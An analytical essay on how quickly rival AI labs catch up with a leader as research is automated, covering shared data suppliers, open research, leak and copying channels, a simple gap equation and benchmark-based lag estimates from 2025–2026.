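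*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that two AI companies released proofs that VP≠VNP about four hours apart, and that an internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques look similar. Both proofs compress the problem in a complicated way and then finish with diagonalization, one of the oldest methods in the field.

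Anthropic proved that, ignoring constants, a table with *n* rows needs at least *n*^((log *n*)^(1/3)) operations, while OpenAI's proof gives the slightly weaker *n*^((log *n*)^(1/4)). 张 also reports differences in some key steps. Both proofs came with code that lets a computer check them. OpenAI could hardly have read Anthropic's proof, devised a variant and formalised it in four hours, so it had probably almost finished its own proof when Anthropic published.

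Keeping the model inside the company therefore gave Anthropic very little lead on this problem. Training methods may be harder to rediscover. Everyone in the field knew Valiant's conjecture, and a program can check a proof. But a lab looking for a better way to train models doesn't know whether one exists and needs expensive experiments to test each candidate. Agents did badly at this in Owen and Bye's test.

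### What makes a repeat more or less likely

Labs that use similar designs, data and chips run into similar faults, such as reinforcement learning that stalls on problems the model never solves. Agents at different labs have also learned from many of the same papers, so they will probably try many of the same fixes.

Merton thought that a scientific genius does the work of many less talented scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. By analogy, a follower might make up for weaker agents by using more of them, but it would need the chips to run them.

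Automated researchers could find methods that people would not think of, such as an odd combination of two hundred settings that no theory explains. This could make rivals less likely to discover the same methods on their own, since their human researchers might never try that combination. But a rival's agents might try it if they were about as capable as the leader's, so such methods would protect a lead best when the leader's agents were also much stronger.

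Secrecy also hides which problems are worth working on. Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to go undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered. Rivals get no hint of that importance from a model that a lab keeps internal.

Labs that stop communicating may also come to study different things. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy reviews, found that the subjects of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year of the war. Agents that mostly read their own lab's private results could make labs diverge much faster, because each result would shape the next experiment within hours.

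### Suppliers that serve several labs

Labs buy much of their training material from other companies. Some of it is training environments, which give a model a task, the software to do it with and a way to score the result. A company that builds a thousand of these for one lab learns which skills the lab wants to improve and how hard the tasks have to be. It can use that experience for its next customer without sharing any of the first lab's files.

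Several suppliers work for both leaders and followers. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) names four American data companies, Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing, whose customers include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese firms. China provided only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to a Forbes figure cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

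These customers are partly paying for access to experts. Mercor, Surge and Turing used to sell mainly data labelled by humans and now sell training environments too. A founder in the business told Epoch AI that these companies' main attraction is that "they have the guys", meaning experts who can write and check the tasks. A follower that hires the same supplier may get some of the same experts, who already know what the leader considered a good task.

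Labs have cut off suppliers for fear of such leaks. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) describes concern that Meta would see its rivals' work. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave, and Microsoft and xAI were looking to pull back (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's motive is less clear, because it had reportedly decided to reduce its business with Scale months before the deal.

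Labs that left Scale avoided a supplier partly owned by a competitor, but they still relied on suppliers that worked for their competitors. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that Surge and others took Scale's place and that more than 35 companies now sell training environments.

In spring 2026 hackers breached Mercor, one of those suppliers, by tampering with a widely used piece of open-source software. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The stolen material may have included details of how labs train their models, which could be more useful to a rival than ordinary customer data. No lab is known to have used it.

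Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two rival data companies, Scale AI and Micro1, have since accused Mercor of helping Chinese labs by selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The accusers would benefit if Mercor lost business. However, Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia next year to attract clients that include Chinese developers.

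Chinese labs could probably manage without American suppliers, though at some disadvantage. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese data companies that appeared about half a year after Silicon Valley's. Records of how people use an application sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, and complete recordings of a work task for about 10,000. Buyers have blacklisted some sellers because their data was so disorganised.

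Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly invested in one of these companies, UniPat. Both develop their own models, so other Chinese labs that bought from UniPat would have the same reason to worry as Scale's customers did.

Labs are also connected through investors, cloud companies and chipmakers. Axios notes that they invest in one another, buy one another's services and rely on the same cloud providers. A cloud company knows how many chips a lab rents and for how long, so it may be able to guess the timing of a large training run but not the method. A chipmaker that speeds up its software for one lab can pass the improvement on to every customer. These connections probably spread engineering improvements more than research ideas, but there is less public evidence about them than about data companies.

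### What open developers publish

Some developers publish nearly everything needed to rebuild a model. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) recommends the technical reports on Pythia and the Olmo models as a guide to what developers outside the closed labs understand. DeepSeek published a reinforcement-learning technique before o1 came out, and any lab could have used it. Small developers can also get training environments from an open collection that the startup Prime Intellect launched in 2025 (TechCrunch, *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents*, 2025).

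Patel and Han's experiments give a rough idea of how fast public knowledge improves. If the gains they found from better data multiply with those from better models and recipes, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, a 1.9-fold gain each year. Amodei's estimate for human-led research inside labs was a fourfold gain each year.

Taken literally, these figures imply that a follower using only public methods would need about twice the leader's compute after one year and four and a half times as much after two. The comparison is very rough because Patel and Han's models were tiny, and public research may be more useful at the frontier than their figures suggest.

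Frontier labs read the same papers as followers do. They don't list which outside methods they use, so it is hard to tell how much they depend on open research. Open research narrows the gap only when a follower gains more from a paper than the leader does, for example when the leader had already found the method privately.

Open research faces two problems that could arise without any action by the leading lab. Lambert calls the sharp fall in openly available data a crucial obstacle to truly open work, and expects open models to stay behind closed ones. He also warned in July 2026 that vague federal oversight could lead to a ban on frontier open models in the near future.

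### Doing research with the leader's own model

A follower can also use the leader's product as a research assistant. This differs from distillation because the follower keeps the code or the experimental result and does not train on the model's answers. Reuters notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors, but a rival's engineers may still use the models for ordinary programming.

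Outsiders can use a released model to produce new research. On the day the two labs published their proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had been looking for a method like this for decades. According to Aaronson, the three wrote that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier.

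Their achievement was in theoretical computer science, which requires few chips. A follower that used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for a new training method would still have to pay for the experiments. A leader can also block such work selectively, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's classifiers, while selling the model to everybody else.

A leader that stopped selling its model would slow its rivals only to the extent that their next-best option was worse. If the leader's product makes a follower's research 2.5 times as fast, another lab's product makes it 2.3 times as fast and the best open-weight model 1.8 times, the follower slows by 8% when the leader withdraws alone and by 28% when every lab with a closed model withdraws. The leader gives up its sales in both cases, so withdrawing alone gains it little in return unless its product is far better than the alternatives.

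### Which channels a leader could close

The table ranks the four channels from the one that depends most on the leader's choices to the one that depends least.

| Channel | What the leader could do | What followers would still have |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's released models as research tools | Stop selling them, or block AI research | Other labs' products, open-weight models and their own models |
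| Shared suppliers | Do the work itself, or pay suppliers to work only for it | Other suppliers, and what former suppliers already know |
| Open research | Stop publishing, and hire some of the best open researchers | Nearly everything that others publish |
| Independent discovery | Hide which problems it has solved | Their own experiments |

The leader fully controls only the first channel, and closing it costs the most revenue. Automation could make the second channel easier to close. If a lab's agents learned to write good tasks and scoring programs, the lab could stop ordering them from suppliers, who would then learn nothing new about its plans.

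Governments could do more than the leader to restrict suppliers. 观察者网 reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants American data companies to choose between US government contracts and customers that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that existing law allows the United States to stop sales of training data to Chinese labs.

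The leader has little power over open research and almost none over what its rivals discover for themselves. Both favour followers with plenty of compute, so a leader that kept secret everything it could would hurt small labs much more than a rival with equally many chips.

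## Whether followers fall further behind as research speeds up

A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the number of discoveries it lacks keeps growing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, missed this in his 2019 post on how one AI project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), a lead big enough to take over the world. He explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021).

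### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

In Kokotajlo's model, labs find ideas and decide whether to share them. Everyone can use a shared idea, but only the discoverer can use a hoarded one until another lab finds it too. The more ideas a lab can use, the faster it finds new ones.

Suppose every lab keeps all its ideas secret. The leader starts with 100 ideas and an otherwise identical follower starts with 50, and both double their stock each year. After two years they have 400 and 200. The follower's shortfall has grown from 50 ideas to 200, but it is still one year behind. It has as many ideas as the leader had a year earlier and finds new ones as fast as the leader did then. Kokotajlo compares the labs to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

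The car comparison only works if the labs have equal resources. A follower with fewer chips makes slower progress with the same ideas, so it also falls further behind in months.

Public knowledge helps the follower instead. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that nobody else has, and a follower gains 10 ideas a year. The follower is three years behind. If general progress speeds up and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, the leader's 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to keep 300 ideas to itself.

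Kokotajlo originally argued that leads were more likely to lengthen than shrink. He later concluded that they shorten automatically as general progress speeds up, and that the leader would need very strong advantages to prevent this.

His correction matters less if the leader makes most of its own discoveries. Patel and Han's figure for public research and Amodei's for research inside labs are rough, but together they suggest that public knowledge accounts for a little under half of a frontier lab's efficiency gains, counted in doublings, compared with nine-tenths for the leader in Kokotajlo's example. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably have enough of a lead to dominate.

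### Replies to Kokotajlo

Paul Christiano's main objection to the 2019 post was that a company that hoards all its technology should fall behind competitors that sell theirs and spend the proceeds on developing more. He thought a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war, but doubted that a company could. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that companies could sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works. AI labs already do this, although customers can still distil their models.

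Another person doubted that a lab stealing the leader's code would have time to master it when a few months counted as a long lead. After the correction, a commenter suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up with the technology because they depend on people. Kokotajlo had thought so in 2019 and still considered this a real factor, but he no longer knew whether it was strong enough to stop the lead from shrinking.

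Another commenter asked what would happen if later ideas were harder to find. Kokotajlo thought the model would probably still apply. Two identical labs would both slow down at the same stage of research, so the follower would stay the same number of months behind, and its shortfall in ideas would grow more slowly.

### An equation for the gap

Kokotajlo's model treats ideas as either public or secret. In practice, secrets leak at different speeds through different channels, which a simple equation can represent. Let *G* be the gap between the leader and a follower, measured in units of progress. The leader makes *g* units a month, the follower makes *h* units a month through its own work, and the channels together close a share *c* of the gap each month. The gap then changes at the rate

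d*G*/d*t* = (*g* − *h*) − *cG*.

A small gap grows and a large one shrinks, until it settles at (*g* − *h*)/*c*.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured *c*. Suppose the leader makes 2 units a month, the follower makes 1, and the channels close 20% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 5 units, or 2.5 months of the leader's work. At that point the follower learns 1 unit a month from the leader and makes 1 itself, so it moves at the leader's speed and stays 2.5 months behind.

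Now suppose automation cuts what the follower learns from staff and papers by three-quarters, and longer hold-back periods and better defences halve what it learns from releases and distillation.

| Channel | Share of the gap closed each month, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Departing staff | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Papers | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Product releases | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Distillation | 0.06 | 0.03 |
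| Total (*c*) | 0.20 | 0.075 |

The gap now eventually settles at 13.3 units, or about 6.7 months of the leader's work, though after a year the follower would be only about five months behind. The two sets of cuts reinforce each other. Reducing only what the follower learns through staff and papers would lengthen the lag to 4 months, and reducing only what it learns through releases and distillation would lengthen it to 3.3 months. A leader that automates its research but keeps selling its best model therefore gains much less than one that automates and stops selling it.

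Theft adds a term *s*, the average share of the gap that it closes each month:

d*G*/d*t* = (*g* − *h*) − (*c* + *s*)*G*.

If a thief succeeds about once a year and each theft closes 60% of the gap, *s* is 0.05 and the average gap falls from 13.3 units to 8, or 4 months. If the thefts came exactly a year apart, the lag would climb to about 4.7 months before each one and drop to about 1.9 months after it. The thief would have to succeed about every five months to fully offset the weaker channels.

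The equation also limits how far behind a follower can fall. Its lag settles at (1 − *h*/*g*)/*c* months, which cannot exceed 1/*c* however fast the leader becomes. The limit is 5 months when *c* is 0.20 and about 13 months when *c* is 0.075.

This limit holds only if the follower can learn the same share of a large gap as of a small one. Bostrom's comparison of a follower to a cyclist who loses the shelter of the rider in front is a reason to doubt that it can. If the follower could absorb no more than 3 units a month, for example, the gap would grow indefinitely once the leader's own speed exceeded the follower's by more than that. The equation also leaves out delays, such as the months a follower must wait before it can query an unreleased model.

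### Whether copying speeds up too

Faster research could have opposite effects on the lag, depending on what happens to the channels.

| Case | *g* | *h* | *c* | Gap in units | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both labs ten times as fast, channels unchanged | 20 | 10 | 0.20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Both labs and all channels ten times as fast | 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 5 | 0.25 |
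| Only the leader ten times as fast | 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 95 | 4.75 |

If both labs speed up but the channels do not, the follower stays 2.5 months behind, and the gap grows from 5 units to 50. If the channels speed up equally, the gap stays at 5 units and the follower is only about a week behind.

Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson argued about which of these is more likely after Forethought published Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The article is about whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. Davidson's arithmetic is similar to that in Kokotajlo's car example. A country with an economy 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but its economy is 128 times as large once economies double every two years.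 Davidson took most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology, and he was less certain about this than about anything else in the article.

In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo replied that leaks, spying and the study of rivals' products happen at a human pace. If one country's progress ran at 100 times the normal speed, engineers elsewhere would still need about as long as they do now to take apart a new product and work out how to make it. Copying would be so slow by comparison that "it might as well not be happening". He added that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems had replaced human staff.

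Davidson agreed about the spies but thought they had never mattered as much as sales and publications, and gave o1 as an example. He also saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than copying, since copiers start with clues.

Kokotajlo and Davidson were imagining different followers. Kokotajlo was thinking of people trying to copy the work of a superhuman AI. He accepted that countries with equally good AI might copy almost 100 times as fast. Davidson had assumed that most countries would have powerful AI of their own or be able to buy it.

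Kokotajlo then pointed out that in *AI 2027*, the AI of a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers by the time the leader's algorithms improve at 100 times the normal rate. It could copy faster than people can, but what it copied would probably be obsolete by the time it finished. Davidson calculated that six months at that pace might equal a millionfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra chips. He compared this to having a thousand times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter, and agreed that the follower might be too slow.

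Davidson still expected the explosion to level off eventually, after which followers would get AI nearly as good as the leader's. They might catch up sooner if several American companies competed to sell their best systems to them. Kokotajlo thought the leader would by then have built so much industry that followers would catch up in AI too late.

Davidson's view seems to fit labs in 2026 better, because Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, not a hundred times, and rivals have capable agents. Kokotajlo's view becomes stronger as the follower's agents fall further behind. A small initial lag could then grow, because weaker agents would slow both the follower's own research and its copying.

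Some channels will also speed up more than others. Agents can read a paper in seconds, test its method overnight and write thousands of queries for distillation, but they cannot shorten a year-long non-compete agreement or make a researcher decide sooner to change jobs. If the other three channels in the example became ten times as fast but staff moves did not, *c* would rise to 1.28, and two labs working ten times as fast would settle about 12 days apart. Even this estimate is too optimistic while a new training run takes three months.

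### What the public scores show

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It then widened again. The table combines SCSP's figures for January 2025 and summer 2026 with Epoch AI's scores for the dates between. The last column uses a rate of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI found was the frontier's average rise after the first reasoning models appeared.

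| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 142 | DeepSeek-R1, about 139 | 3 | 2.6 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | Kimi K3, 158 | 5 | 4.3 |

The scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI gives a range of 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so a change of two or three points in the gap may be noise. Converting points to months adds uncertainty, because the frontier rises in jumps. Kimi K2.6 was 6.6 months behind by the table's method, but the first American model to beat its score, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out only five months earlier.

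A gap can also look small when it is expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Kimi K3 scores about 3% lower than Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, but that difference represents about four months of progress.

Comparisons between open-weight and closed models give similar lags, partly because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, then at four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months in METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On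 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

These lags show no clear trend over a year in which Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, but the studies used different tests, so they could easily miss a change of a month or so. Even if the lag stays the same, the difference in ability can grow. According to Mozilla, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If the doubling time halved, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long.

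Public benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, and the difference suggests that this raises open models' scores more. Like SCSP, the study found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

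The choice of test also affects comparisons over longer periods. Once every new model scores near the maximum on a benchmark, a follower can seem to have caught up even if the leader is still ahead on harder tasks. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* therefore uses different benchmarks for each era and scores models relative to the best of their time. By this method, open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, but DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o that December, seven months after GPT-4o came out. Followers were therefore catching up faster well before labs handed much research to agents.

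### What the public scores leave out

All these comparisons date a model from its release, but the leader's researchers may have been using it for months by then. The lag between the labs' best internal models is

public lag + leader's hold-back period − follower's hold-back period.

Suppose the leader holds its models back for fifteen weeks, which is how long Anthropic's staff had a model comparable to Fable 5 before the public did. A follower that is 93 days behind in public releases, and that releases its own models immediately, would actually be about six and a half months behind. If the follower held its models back for four weeks, it would be about five and a half months behind.

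If the leader holds its models back for longer before release, the public lag can shrink while the real one grows. For example, followers might go from four months behind the leader's public models to three, while the leader goes from holding its models back for six weeks to six months. Charts of released models would show followers catching up. But their lag behind the models the leader's own researchers use would have grown from about five and a half months to nine, leaving aside any delay in the followers' own releases.

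According to Mowshowitz, scores from recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in METR's study from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. An estimate based only on released models would therefore understate how fast followers now have to move to keep up.

Labs can also get more out of a model than their customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times the compute ordinary users have. A benchmark score would not show the difference between a rival running a hundred copies of a model and its owner running a million.

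An auditor such as METR could measure the real lag between labs without revealing their methods. It could give every lab's best internal model the same private tests on the same day each quarter, and publish only how many months second and third place were behind first. The results would leave out Chinese labs unless they agreed to take part.

### Patterns that would support each position

If automation and secrecy are closing the channels through which rivals catch up, the lag between labs' internal models should grow in months, not just in points, and it should start growing after a leader's agents take over much of its research. The lags between public models held steady in 2026, which is slight evidence against this, but the restrictions on distillation and new releases are too recent to have affected those lags much.

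If the frontier moved twice as fast and followers still lagged by three or four months, that would support the view that knowledge keeps spreading. The gap in points would double. A four-month lag is about 5 points when the frontier gains 14 points a year, and would be about 9 at 28 points a year. The evidence would be most convincing for followers with few chips, since those with many might keep up through their own research.

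Comparing rich and poor labs is the best test of whether compute and money determine how far behind a lab falls. In spring 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot's was nearly eight points below the leader. That fits the theory, but the American labs also hire from one another constantly, which could also explain why their scores are close. Amazon fits less well, because it has plenty of money and its open-weight model is further behind than Moonshot's, though it may have put less effort into the model.

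People who think AI does not yet do the research that matters would expect labs that rely heavily on agents to gain little ground on labs that use them less, after accounting for differences in compute and hiring. Nobody can make that comparison yet, because METR has studied only one lab's acceleration in depth. A similar study of a lab that has automated less would help more than another year of public benchmark scores.

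A sudden gain by one follower would suggest theft if the follower had released nothing similar before, had made no important hires, and had no new public model to learn from. Even then, its own researchers or agents might have made a discovery.
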